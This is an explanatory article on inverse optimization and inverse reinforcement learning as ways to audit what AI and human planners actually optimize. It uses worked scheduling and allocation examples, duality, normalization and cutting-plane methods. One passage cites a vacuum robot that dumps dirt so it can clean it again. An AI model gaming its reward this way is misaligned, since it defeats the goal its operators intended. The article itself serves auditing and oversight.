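# Inverse optimization as a way to audit the objectives of AI planners

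## What is inverse optimization, and what would it audit?

Inverse optimization is a family of mathematical methods for working out which goal would make a given set of decisions the best ones available. Ordinary optimization starts from a goal and a list of restrictions and computes the best decision. The methods come from operations research, the field that applies mathematics to scheduling, routing and allocating resources. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the subject, lists uses in transport, health care and power systems.

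Most of this work studies people, such as drivers, doctors and staff who plan factory production. The mathematics doesn't require a person, so the same methods apply to software that draws up schedules or divides resources. Here, a *planner* is any system that chooses a schedule, an allocation or a course of action. It may be a solver (a program that computes the best answer to a mathematical problem), a policy that a machine has learned, or an agent built on a language model. Auditing a planner's objective means finding out, from outside, what its decisions favour.

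### One schedule, forwards and backwards

Suppose a hospital has one MRI scanner, with time for eight one-hour scans tomorrow. Doctors have requested scans for six inpatients and five outpatients, so at least three of the eleven patients must wait.

The *decision variables* are the numbers the scheduler has to choose. Here they are x₁, the number of inpatient scans to postpone, and x₂, the number of outpatient scans to postpone. The *constraints* are the restrictions on these variables. The sum of x₁ and x₂ must be at least 3, x₁ must be between 0 and 6, and x₂ must be between 0 and 5. The *feasible set* consists of the pairs that satisfy every constraint. It includes (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 3), but not (1, 1), which would leave nine scans for eight hours.

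The *objective* ranks the feasible decisions. If the hospital sets the cost of postponing an inpatient scan at 20 and an outpatient scan at 30, the scheduler minimizes 20x₁ + 30x₂. Postponing three inpatients gives a total of 60, postponing three outpatients gives 90, a mixture falls in between, and no feasible pair gives less than 60. This objective is linear, meaning it multiplies each variable by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. The coefficients (20, 30) form the *cost vector*. Coefficients that multiply named goals, such as short waits or little overtime, are usually called *weights*. The variables, constraints and objective together form the *forward problem*.

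Suppose an outsider knows the constraints but not the cost vector, and sees the schedule (3, 0), in which three inpatients are postponed and no outpatients are. The inverse problem is to find the costs (c₁, c₂) that would make this schedule optimal. Exchanging a postponed inpatient for a postponed outpatient must not lower the total cost, so c₁ can be no greater than c₂. Postponing a fourth inpatient must not lower it either, so c₁ cannot be negative. Every pair that meets these two conditions makes the schedule optimal, and together these pairs form what Chan and colleagues call the *inverse-feasible set*. The set includes the hospital's actual costs, (20, 30), as well as (1, 100) and (20, 20). It also includes (0, 0), under which all schedules are equally good.

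The schedule therefore shows that outpatient delays count for at least as much as inpatient delays, but not how much more. Observing a year of identical days would not narrow this down. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) points out that when a decision sits at a corner of the feasible set, as (3, 0) does, observing it again cannot shrink the range of cost vectors that explain it.

Industrial cases have the same structure but many more variables. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dow Chemical Company plant that makes several products on one production unit, always in the same order. The planners decide how many consecutive batches of each product to run before switching to the next. A product's stock at the end of a period equals its previous stock, plus any batch the plant made, minus demand. Further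 constraints limit the stocks, the length of each run and the length of each full cycle. The researchers could write down the decisions and constraints but not the objective, so they interviewed a planner and listed *candidate terms*, possible goals such as a low cost of holding stock. They then used inverse optimization to estimate the weights of these terms from past production plans.

### Decisions that follow one another

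The scanner problem covers only tomorrow, but a patient left waiting tomorrow is back in the queue the day after. The standard model for a series of linked decisions like this is the *Markov decision process*. It has states (here, how many patients of each kind are waiting in the morning), actions (how many of each to scan) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible queue tomorrow given today's queue and action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, for instance minus 20 for every inpatient and minus 30 for every outpatient left waiting. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward t days ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning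 that trains systems to find such policies.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses this. In the formal problem in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025), the analyst knows the whole decision process except the rewards, has some information about an expert's policy, and looks for rewards that make the policy optimal. (The paper minimizes costs instead, which amounts to changing the sign.) The idea is similar to revealed preference in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences mostly considers single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning considers long sequences of them.

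Inverse reinforcement learning is formally a special case of inverse optimization. Junca and Leiva treat it this way, as does Dong (2026) in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. In practice, the two suit different problems. Dixit and colleagues recommend inverse reinforcement learning where the process is hard to model in detail, as with a helicopter flying in changing weather. Inverse optimization needs explicit constraints, which are often easy to specify for a scheduler because opening hours, machine capacities and business rules are usually written down.

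### Two literatures that seldom met

Geophysicists studied inverse problems before operations researchers did, because they had to infer quantities they could not measure, such as the radius of the Earth's core, from ones they could. The first inverse optimization method came partly from that field. In *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, Burton and Toint (1992) considered a network of links, each with a cost, and a set of routes through it that are assumed to be the cheapest. In their seismic example, the links join cells of rock and the costs are the times that earthquake waves take to cross them. In their traffic example, the links are roads. Road planners have their own figures for what each road costs a driver in time or money, but Burton and Toint wrote that the cost in the driver's mind is "complex and often different from that used by the planners". Their method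 finds the smallest change to the planners' figures, measured by the sum of squared changes, that makes each observed route cost no more than any alternative.

Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization* (2001) extended this to all linear programs, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, such as the scanner schedule. Their method starts from a specified cost vector and a feasible decision, and looks for the smallest change to the costs that makes the decision optimal. If the size of the change is the sum of the absolute changes in the coefficients, or the largest of them, the inverse problem is also a linear program, so ordinary software can solve it. One use they had in mind was to find road tolls that would lead drivers, each seeking their own cheapest route, to produce the traffic pattern that is best for everyone. Chan and colleagues separate such *design* uses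 from *estimation*, where the analyst wants to learn how existing decisions came about, as in an audit.

In machine learning, the computer scientist Stuart Russell informally proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of the algorithms assume that the analyst knows the entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell named two purposes for the method. The first was apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill by watching an expert, and the second was "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system". The second purpose is close to an audit, except that it examines an animal rather than a scheduler.

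Much of the later work was on apprenticeship, which has a different standard of success. In the usual formulation, as Junca and Leiva describe it, the learner seeks a policy that does about as well as the expert under every cost function in some agreed class, without having to identify which function is the expert's. That suits a robot that has to drive or fly, but it does little for an auditor, who wants to know the function. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) makes a related criticism from operations research, that guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning typically concern how well a policy learns and seldom whether the data pin down the preferences behind it. This may be a fair description of the typical paper, but there are clear exceptions. For example, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterized all the reward functions that lead to a given policy in one important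 class of problems.

Both traditions found that many objectives can explain the same behaviour, but they chose among those objectives differently. Burton and Toint, and later Ahuja and Orlin, stayed as close as possible to a cost vector they already had. Ng and Russell had no such starting point, and preferred rewards that separated the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives. Chan and colleagues say the two fields evolved in parallel, and in 2025 Junca and Leiva still found the relationship between them "relatively underexplored". A third tradition comes from economics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that several methods that economists and machine-learning researchers had developed independently belong to a single class of optimization problems.

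### Three things people call a planner's objective

The question "What is this scheduler optimizing?" can refer to at least three objectives. The *stated objective* is the one the operator says the planner pursues. The second is the formula in the solver's code or, for a learned policy, the reward engineers used to train it. The third, a *behavioural objective*, is any objective that reproduces the planner's decisions, whether or not anything inside the planner represents it.

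The objective that fits a planner's logs can differ from the stated one without anyone lying. Suppose the hospital promises to treat inpatients and outpatients alike, and its software gives both kinds of delay a penalty of 20. Every way of postponing exactly three scans is then optimal, but the solver always returns the schedule that postpones three inpatients because of the order in which a programmer listed the variables. Inpatients therefore wait longer, and the logs fit an objective with a penalty of 20 for delaying an inpatient and 30 for delaying an outpatient, which appears in no policy document or line of code.

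The coded objective can also differ from the stated one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on how robots might learn what people want, describes a vacuum robot whose owner wants a clean floor but whose coded reward is for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

A learned policy's decisions may also fail to maximize the reward used in training, either because training stopped before the policy was optimal or because the policy later faces conditions that training never covered. Inverse methods use only the decisions, so they recover a behavioural objective, which may differ from the training reward. The same caution applies to people. The method used by Dixit and colleagues assumes, perhaps reasonably, that an experienced planner has a "mental objective function".

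### What an auditor could do with a log of decisions

An auditor might want to *estimate weights*, meaning how much the planner gives up on one goal to gain on another. Junca and Leiva give the example of driving, where arriving quickly, safely and cheaply all matter and the hard part is balancing them. Estimating weights gives the most informative result but is also the most demanding, because the auditor needs both the right list of candidate terms and data that separate their effects. As in the scanner example, a single schedule may establish only that one weight is no smaller than another.

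*Testing a stated objective* is less demanding. Suppose the hospital announces that an inpatient's delay counts double, so the stated cost vector is (2, 1). The observed schedule, which postpones three inpatients, then costs 6, while postponing three outpatients would have cost 3. The difference of 3 is the *suboptimality loss*, which measures how much worse the observed decision scores under an objective than the best feasible decision. If the constraints are right, an exact optimizer of the stated objective would not have produced this schedule. Ahuja and Orlin's formulation instead measures the smallest total change to the stated costs that would make the schedule optimal. Here that change is 1, for instance from (2, 1) to (1, 1). Neither calculation requires the auditor to know the true weights. However, passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A hospital that promised equal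 treatment, (1, 1), would pass even if it postponed only inpatients every day, because that objective gives both kinds of delay the same cost.

The remaining task is *predicting decisions in new cases*. On an ordinary day with too many requests, (20, 30) and (1, 100) both lead to the forecast that inpatients will wait. But suppose that one day each outpatient scan needs two hours, so that the requests total sixteen hours and the scheduler must free eight. Under (20, 30), the lowest-cost choice is to postpone four outpatients, at a cost of 120. Under (1, 100), it is to postpone all six inpatients and one outpatient, at a cost of 106. The two cost vectors therefore give different forecasts of whom the hospital will turn away, even though both explained the original schedule perfectly. An auditor can at least check a forecast against decisions held back from the estimation, but can't check weights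 that directly. Dixit and colleagues went back to an expert planner at Dow to ask whether their weights made sense.

An outsider may have little besides the planner's decisions to work with. The operator may keep the code secret, and even the code may not settle what the objective is, as the tie between inpatients and outpatients shows. Sometimes the operator does not know the objective either. Dixit and colleagues give several reasons for this in manufacturing, including costs that are hard to quantify, such as the effect of wear on a plant's reliability, uncertainty about future demand that planners consider but no model contains, effects on other sites in the supply chain, and lack of documentation. They also cite studies that applied inverse optimization to decisions such as allocating financial aid and drawing electoral districts, where institutions have reasons to leave their priorities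 vague.

Besides a log of decisions, the auditor needs to know what else the planner could have done. If three of the six inpatients were too ill to leave their wards that day, postponing those three was optimal under any nonnegative penalties for postponement, so the auditor can't learn from the log how the hospital weighs one kind of patient against the other.

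## How is a cost vector recovered from an observed solution?

In the scanner example, comparing the observed schedule with a few alternatives was enough to find the costs that explain it. A chemical plant or a railway has too many feasible decisions to compare this way. Chan and colleagues note that early researchers who relied on such comparisons mostly kept to problems with a finite number of alternatives, such as choosing a route through a network. Linear programming avoids these comparisons because the constraints can provide a short proof that a decision is optimal. The inverse problem is then to find the costs for which such a proof exists.

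### Proving that a schedule is the cheapest

The hospital's scheduler minimized 20x₁ + 30x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of postponed inpatient and outpatient scans. It postponed three inpatient scans, at a cost of 60. Two of the constraints, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≥ 0, are enough to prove that no feasible schedule costs less. Adding 20 times the first to 10 times the second gives 20x₁ + 30x₂ ≥ 60, and the left side is the total cost.

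The multipliers 20 and 10 are *dual variables*. Each constraint has one, which measures how much the lowest possible cost rises when the constraint tightens by one unit. If the hospital had to postpone four scans instead of three, the lowest possible cost would rise by 20. If a new rule forced it to postpone at least one outpatient, the cost would rise by 10, from 60 to 70. The upper limits of six inpatients and five outpatients made no difference to the choice, so their multipliers are zero.

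The general forward problem is to minimize the total cost, c·x, subject to Ax ≥ b. Each row of the matrix A, written aᵢ, holds the coefficients of one constraint, and bᵢ is the number on its right-hand side. At an observed decision x̂, a constraint is *binding* if aᵢ·x̂ equals bᵢ exactly, and otherwise it has *slack*. The decision x̂ is optimal exactly when there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

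c = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λₘaₘ, with λᵢ = 0 for every constraint that has slack.

In matrix notation the equation is c = Aᵀλ. The condition on slack is called *complementary slackness* because, for every constraint, either the slack or the multiplier must be zero. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2025) credits this condition to George Dantzig's work in the late 1940s.

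Such multipliers prove that x̂ is optimal. The cost c·x of any feasible x is the sum of the terms λᵢ(aᵢ·x), which is at least the sum of the terms λᵢbᵢ. For x̂ the two sums are equal, because only binding constraints have positive multipliers, so no feasible x has a lower cost than x̂. Conversely, if no such multipliers exist, Farkas's lemma guarantees that some direction from x̂ lowers the cost and respects every binding constraint. The other constraints have slack, so a small enough step in that direction satisfies them too, and x̂ was not optimal.

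An equivalent test replaces complementary slackness with *strong duality*, which requires c·x̂ to equal b·λ. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice hardly matters when the decision is exactly optimal, but that the two tests give different measures of error when it is not.

The forward problem is to find x from a known c, but in the inverse problem the auditor already knows x̂ and can start by listing the binding constraints. The remaining unknowns, c and λ, appear only in linear equations and inequalities, so the problem is easy to solve. It becomes much harder if the auditor knows only the total cost of the decision, as when an operator publishes the total cost of its schedules but not the schedules. *The Inverse Optimal Value Problem*, by Ahmed and Guan, considers the problem of finding costs that bring a linear program's optimal value as close as possible to a given number, and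 proves that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

### The cone of binding constraints

The coefficients aᵢ of a constraint form an arrow, called its *normal*, that is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary and points into the feasible set. All the sums of nonnegative multiples of several arrows form a *cone*, a wedge extending without limit from the origin. The optimality condition therefore means that the inverse-feasible set is the cone spanned by the normals of the binding constraints. In the scanner example, the normals are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their nonnegative combinations have the form (λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂). These are the cost vectors with c₂ ≥ c₁ ≥ 0, the same set the comparisons gave.

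*Pooled Inverse Optimization* notes that the observed decision is the only optimal one exactly when the cost vector lies strictly inside the cone. The hospital's costs of (20, 30) are inside it, but costs of (20, 20) would lie on its edge, where other schedules tie with the observed one.

Many planners maximize a benefit instead of minimizing a cost. Suppose an allocator divides up to ten hours of computing time between two departments, granting x₁ hours to the first and x₂ to the second. It maximizes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights it places on those hours. The first department can use at most eight hours and the second at most six, so the constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6. The observed allocation is (8, 2).

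Maximizing a benefit is the same as minimizing its negative, and a "≤" constraint becomes a "≥" constraint when both sides change sign. These two changes cancel out. The weights must still be a nonnegative combination of the binding constraints' coefficients, although the normals now point out of the feasible set. At (8, 2) the limit on total hours is binding, with normal (1, 1), and so is the first department's limit, with normal (1, 0). The second department's limit has four hours of slack and drops out. The weights must therefore have the form (λ₁ + λ₂, λ₁), which means that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0. Other allocations would have told the auditor different things:

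| Observed allocation | Binding constraints | Weights that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | total hours, first department's limit | w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0 |
| (4, 6) | total hours, second department's limit | w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0 |
| (6, 4) | total hours | w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0 |
| (8, 1) | first department's limit | w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ = 0 |
| (7, 2) | none | w₁ = w₂ = 0 |

Fewer binding constraints give a narrower cone and so a more definite answer, but that answer depends on the constraints being listed correctly. If they are, (8, 1) implies that the allocator places no value on the second department, since it left unused an hour that the department could have had. A likelier explanation may be that one hour went to maintenance, leaving only nine available. The limit on total hours was then binding, and the weights again need only satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0.

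The allocation (7, 2) lies in the interior of the feasible set, where no constraint binds, so it is optimal only if all the weights are zero. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2019), in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit*, regard this as the main weakness of the exact method, which fails for any interior decision, however close to the boundary. They also show that the strong-duality test can accept decisions that break a constraint. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records the allocation as (9, 2), which exceeds both the first department's limit and the total available. Under weights of (4, 5), this allocation scores 46, the same as the best feasible allocation, (4, 6). The strong-duality equation therefore holds, and the test accepts weights that favour the second department. An auditor should therefore check that each logged decision is feasible before looking for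 weights.

### The smallest correction to a stated objective

Suppose the operator says that the allocator weighs the departments equally, (1, 1). These weights satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0, so the allocation (8, 2) is consistent with them. But (1, 1) lies on the edge of the cone, and (4, 6) is equally good under these weights. Buchheim and Duer distinguish an *optimistic* version of the inverse problem, in which the target decision has to be one of the optimal ones, from a *pessimistic* version, in which it has to be the only optimal one. Equal weights satisfy the optimistic version, which is the usual one in inverse optimization, but not the pessimistic version, which requires w₁ > w₂ > 0.

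Now suppose the operator says the weights are (1, 1.2), which slightly favour the second department. The only multipliers that produce these weights from the two normals are 1.2 for the limit on total hours and −0.2 for the first department's limit. The second multiplier is negative, so (8, 2) isn't optimal under the stated weights. Moving an hour from the first department to the second would have increased the objective by 0.2.

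To correct a stated cost vector c, Ahuja and Orlin's method looks for the vector d that solves

minimize ‖d − c‖ subject to d = Aᵀλ, λ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 for every constraint with slack.

The size of the change, ‖d − c‖, is the sum of the absolute changes under the L1 norm and the largest of them under the L∞ norm. The constraints are already linear, but the absolute values in the objective are not. For the L1 norm, Ahuja and Orlin write each change dⱼ − cⱼ as αⱼ − βⱼ, an increase minus a decrease, with both parts nonnegative, and minimize the sum of all the αⱼ and βⱼ. In the best solution, αⱼ and βⱼ are never both positive, because lowering both by the same amount would reduce the sum without affecting the change. The sum therefore equals the total absolute change, and the problem is a linear program. For the L∞ norm, it is enough to add one variable t, require every change to lie between −t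 and t, and minimize t.

Zhang and Liu (1996), in *Calculating some inverse linear programming problems*, had already suggested a method for general linear programs. Ahuja and Orlin extended the L1 version so that changes to different coefficients can carry different penalties. An auditor could set a high penalty on changing a well-documented coefficient, such as a contract price, so that the method adjusts the doubtful ones instead. Ahuja and Orlin also proved, under mild conditions, that if a forward problem with linear costs can be solved efficiently, so can its inverse under either norm. Scheduling problems with whole-number decisions may be hard to solve even in the forward direction, and they usually have no compact proof of optimality to build on.

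In the allocator example, the corrected weights must satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂, but the stated w₂ exceeds w₁ by 0.2. The smallest L1 correction is therefore 0.2. Raising w₁ to 1.2, lowering w₂ to 1, or setting both to any value in between achieves it, so the method can't identify which weight the operator misstated. The L∞ norm gives a single answer, (1.1, 1.1), with a largest change of 0.1. The squared distance that Burton and Toint used also gives (1.1, 1.1), but minimizing it requires a quadratic program instead of a linear one.

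The L1 correction measures how wrong the stated trade-off is. In a second interpretation, given by Ahuja and Orlin, it equals the most that the stated objective could improve if each variable moved by at most one unit and only the binding constraints applied. Here that means moving one hour, for a gain of 0.2. The suboptimality loss measures how much the error in the trade-off mattered on the day, because it counts the whole improvement that the planner passed up. The allocator could have moved four hours and reached (4, 6), so the loss is 0.8. If the second department's limit had been three hours instead of six, the loss would have been only 0.2, but the correction would have been the same.

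The size of the correction is better read as a lower limit on how far the operator's claim is from the true weights, and the corrected weights are not an estimate of the true ones. The closest point of the cone to a vector outside it always lies on the cone's boundary, so whenever a correction is needed, the planner's decision ties with some alternative under the corrected objective. If the allocator's real weights were (3, 1), the method would still return about (1.1, 1.1), because the operator claimed (1, 1.2). The size of the correction also depends on the units of the claim, so stating the same preferences as (10, 12) would make it ten times as large.

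### Excluding the zero vector

The zero vector fits any log of feasible decisions, so it belongs to every inverse-feasible set, and a solver may return it if nothing in the formulation prevents this. A stated cost vector gives only partial protection. Suppose the operator says that only the second department counts, (0, 1). The L1 method can raise w₁ to 1 and return (1, 1), or lower w₂ to 0 and return (0, 0). Both corrections have size 1, and no smaller one exists, so the method may return the zero vector, which would imply that the allocator has no preferences.

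The remedy is *normalization*, a rule that fixes the scale of the cost vector. Multiplying all costs by the same positive number never changes which decisions are optimal, so in principle fixing the scale loses nothing. In practice, though, each rule in use has side effects.

Chan, Lee and Terekhov require the absolute values of the costs to sum to 1. When the costs cannot be negative, the costs themselves must sum to 1, and the inverse problem remains a linear program. For the allocator, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0 then means that w₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, which is easy to report. If the costs can have either sign, the set of vectors that satisfy the rule is no longer convex. A set is *convex* if it contains every point between any two of its members, which makes optimizing over it manageable. Here (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both satisfy the rule, but the point halfway between them is the zero vector, which does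 not.

Fixing the sum of the entries, without taking absolute values, avoids this difficulty and still excludes the zero vector. But as *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) notes, it also excludes any nonzero solution whose entries sum to zero. For example, it would miss an allocator that rewarded one department's hours and penalized the other's equally, with weights (1, −1).

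Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, suggest setting one weight to 1 when part of the objective is known in advance. In their model of a shopper, the price paid has a coefficient of 1 in the objective, and the method estimates only the value of the goods. This is a natural choice if the planner's objective certainly includes money. But if the auditor gives a weight of 1 to a term that the planner's objective doesn't include, the method can't recover the true objective.

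Normalization can also make an answer look more certain than it is. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* gives an example with two variables and the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, where the observed decision is (0, 0). The normals are (1, 0) and (1, −1), so infinitely many cost vectors fit, even after fixing the scale. If the analyst also assumes nonnegative costs, only (1, 0) remains, but most of that precision comes from the assumption. When several vectors remain, the one a solver returns fits the observed decision no better than the others. An auditor can instead report the range of each weight by finding its smallest and largest values within the cone.

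### Objectives with diminishing returns

A linear objective gives the tenth hour of computing time the same value as the first, which is often unrealistic. A more flexible model writes the objective as θ₁f₁(x) + … + θₚfₚ(x), where the auditor chooses the functions fₖ, such as energy use or the square of a waiting time, and estimates the weights θₖ. If the functions are convex, meaning that they curve upwards, the weights are nonnegative and the constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 are convex too, a similar proof of optimality exists. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

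θ₁∇f₁(x̂) + … + θₚ∇fₚ(x̂) + λ₁∇g₁(x̂) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x̂) = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 for every constraint with slack.

The *gradient* ∇f lists how fast f changes with each variable. The equation means that at the observed decision, the binding constraints exactly block any pull towards a better value of the objective. This holds at every optimal decision if some point satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

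The auditor evaluates the gradients at a known point, where they are just numbers, however complicated the functions are. The equation is then linear in θ and λ, as before. Chan and colleagues credit Iyengar and Kang (2005) with the general result, which also covers a broader class called conic problems. If only the objective is unknown and its gradient is linear in the unknown weights, finding the weights closest to a prior guess is a convex problem.

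The weights recovered for the allocator depend heavily on the choice of functions. Suppose it maximizes w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, so that each extra hour is worth less than the one before. At (8, 2) the gradient is (w₁/8, w₂/2), which must lie in the same cone as before, so w₁/8 must be at least w₂/2. The first department's weight is therefore at least four times the second's. The same allocation was consistent with equal weights under the linear model, but under the logarithmic model equal weights would have produced (5, 5), so the operator's claim of equal treatment fails. A single allocation can't show which model is right.

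More data may not expose a wrong formula either, if the formula is flexible enough. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated 200 purchasing decisions over five products by a shopper whose satisfaction depended on square roots of the quantities. They then fitted a quadratic objective by minimizing violations of the KKT conditions. The relative error was 5.4% on the data used for fitting and 6% on new data. That may be accurate enough for forecasting purchases, but the fitted formula is a behavioural objective, not the one that generated the decisions.

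### Inferring constraints as well

So far the auditor has known the constraints, but sometimes the objective is known and some of the constraints are not. *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (2020) deals with this case. If the observed decision is optimal, every lower-cost decision must have been infeasible. Suppose the hospital insists that its costs are (2, 1), even though it postponed three inpatients. If the hospital is right, some unstated rule must have excluded every lower-cost schedule, including the one that postpones three outpatients. A ban on postponing outpatients would do this, and so would a rule that at least three inpatients must wait. The auditor can't tell from the schedule which rule applied, but knows that the hospital needs to produce such a rule in its defence.

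Estimating costs and constraints together is harder, because the unknown multipliers now multiply unknown coefficients. Chan and Kaw (2020), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, nevertheless found an efficient method for cases where the constraints' left-hand-side coefficients are unknown. For each constraint, the method solves a convex problem to compute how close that constraint can come to binding at the observed decision. It then selects the constraint that can come closest and returns its normal as the cost vector.

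Other versions of the problem have no such shortcut. Buchheim and Duer let both the objective and the right-hand sides of the constraints depend on adjustable parameters. When the constraints are inequalities, even deciding whether some choice of parameters makes a given decision optimal is NP-hard. Rewriting the constraints as equations with nonnegative variables makes the question tractable when the whole decision is known, but it is hard again if the log records only some of the variables.

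Chan and Kaw observe that if the analyst can choose the constraint coefficients freely, some nonzero cost vector can always make the observed decision exactly optimal. A perfect fit is then no evidence about the planner, whichever algorithm is used. The constraints in an audit therefore have to come from sources other than the decisions, such as staff rosters, machine capacities or written rules.

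## How does recovery work for discrete and sequential decisions?

The linear method assumes that a planner can divide its resources into arbitrarily small amounts. Most schedulers can't, because a surgeon can't be split between two theatres or a truck between two routes. Optimization software treats such choices as *mixed-integer programs*, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers.

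Suppose the allocator again has ten hours of computing time but can now run only whole jobs. Job A needs six hours and job B needs five, so it can't run both. It runs A and leaves four hours idle. All this shows about B is that its weight is no larger than A's. Under the linear method, however, the limit on hours has slack, so its multiplier is zero, and the remaining binding constraints imply that B's weight is zero or negative. The error arises because the method compares the real schedule with an impossible one that runs A and 80% of B. Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, warn that ignoring whole-number requirements in this way can give arbitrarily bad approximations.

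Some discrete problems don't have this difficulty. In the scanner example, every corner of the feasible set is a whole-number schedule, so the linear method gives the right answer. Dong notes that the same is true of network-flow problems with whole-number supplies and capacities, though additional constraints can remove this property.

Other integer programs do have proofs of optimality, but the proofs are very long. Chan and colleagues explain that the dual of an integer program is a function, which needs a value for each of a huge number of possible resource limits. The dual of a linear program needs only one multiplier per constraint. Schaefer (2009) built an exact inverse method on the integer program's dual function, but the number of variables and constraints in the method grows exponentially.

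### Proposing weights and looking for a better schedule

The practical alternative goes back to direct comparison, but considers only the alternatives that matter and finds them as it goes. Wang proposed this *cutting-plane method* for inverse integer problems in 2009. It starts from the operator's stated weights and an empty list of alternatives, and repeats four steps:

1. Solve a *master problem*, which finds the weights closest to the stated ones that make the observed decision at least as good as every alternative on the list.
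2. Solve the forward problem under those weights.
3. If the solution scores better than the observed decision, add it to the list and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise stop, because the observed decision is optimal under the proposed weights.

For a planner that maximizes w·x, each new alternative xᵏ adds the constraint w·xᵏ ≤ w·x̂, called a *cut* because it removes the weights just proposed. The auditor knows xᵏ and x̂, so the constraint is linear in w. Under the L1 or L∞ norm, the master problem is therefore a linear program.

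Suppose two more jobs arrive, C needing five hours and D needing four. The operator says that jobs A, B, C and D are worth 6, 5, 2 and 4. The allocator runs B and C. With the L1 norm, the method could proceed as follows:

| Round | Proposed weights (A, B, C, D) | Value of B and C | Best schedule | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5, 2, 4) | 7 | A and D, worth 10 | w_A + w_D ≤ w_B + w_C |
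| 2 | (3, 5, 2, 4) | 7 | B and D, worth 9 | w_D ≤ w_C |
| 3 | (5, 5, 2, 2) | 7 | B and C, tied at 7 | none |

Only two of the eight alternative schedules had to enter the list. As before, other corrections of the same size exist.

The method always stops if the forward solver returns corners of the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains every feasible decision, because there are finitely many corners and each unsuccessful round adds a new one. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a run may take too long to finish. An unfinished run still gives a lower bound on the correction, because adding constraints can never make the smallest correction smaller. After the first round above, for example, the auditor knows that the stated values are wrong by at least 3 in total.

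The method requires only a way to solve the forward problem under chosen weights, without dual variables or access to the planner's internal workings. For a log of many schedules, Bodur and colleagues run a separate search for each day's alternatives and put all the resulting constraints into one master problem. An auditor usually can't use the planner itself as the solver, because they can't set the weights in its hidden objective. They have to model the scheduling problem and supply a solver.

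That solver doesn't always have to be exact. If a heuristic finds a feasible schedule that is better than the observed one, the resulting constraint is valid. But if the heuristic doesn't find a better schedule, one may still exist.

### How hard the inverse problem is

Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, found that the inverse problem is hard in the opposite way from the forward problem. An example of the forward problem is deciding whether any schedule is worth at least 10. If one is, that schedule proves it. Questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs like this form the class NP. For integer programs in general, this question is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP.

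The corresponding inverse question is whether any weights within a given distance of the stated ones make the observed decision optimal. Bulut and Ralphs proved that this question is coNP-complete. Being in coNP means that a "no" answer has a short proof, in this case a short list of feasible decisions that together rule out all weights within that distance. In the example, the schedule that runs A and D is enough to rule out every correction smaller than 3. To establish a "yes", the auditor must show that no feasible schedule beats the observed one under the proposed weights, and no short general proof of this is known.

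An auditor can therefore refute a stated objective by showing one schedule that scores better on that objective, which anyone can check. But confirming that a schedule was optimal may take a full run of the solver.

The inverse problem is not much harder than the forward one. Bulut and Ralphs showed that verifying the exact optimal value is equally hard for both, because both tasks are complete for the class Dᴾ, which combines an NP question with a coNP question. They also showed that, under the L1 and L∞ norms, an algorithm with instant answers to forward questions could solve the inverse problem in polynomial time. This extends Ahuja and Orlin's result that an easy forward problem has an easy inverse. This guarantee is theoretical, and the simple four-step method may need far more rounds.

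### Making the search faster

Most of the computing time goes into the forward problem. Bodur and colleagues observed that step 3 doesn't need the best schedule, since any feasible schedule that beats the observed one gives a valid cut. Alternatives close to the observed decision are often easier to find and give stronger constraints. Their method therefore searches a *trust region*, a small neighbourhood of the observed decision, and doubles the region's size when it contains no better alternative. In the four-job example, this search would find the schedule that swaps C for D before the one that replaces both B and C with A and D. The method occasionally removes the trust region so that it doesn't miss important distant alternatives. It also stops each search after about five seconds if it has found a better alternative.

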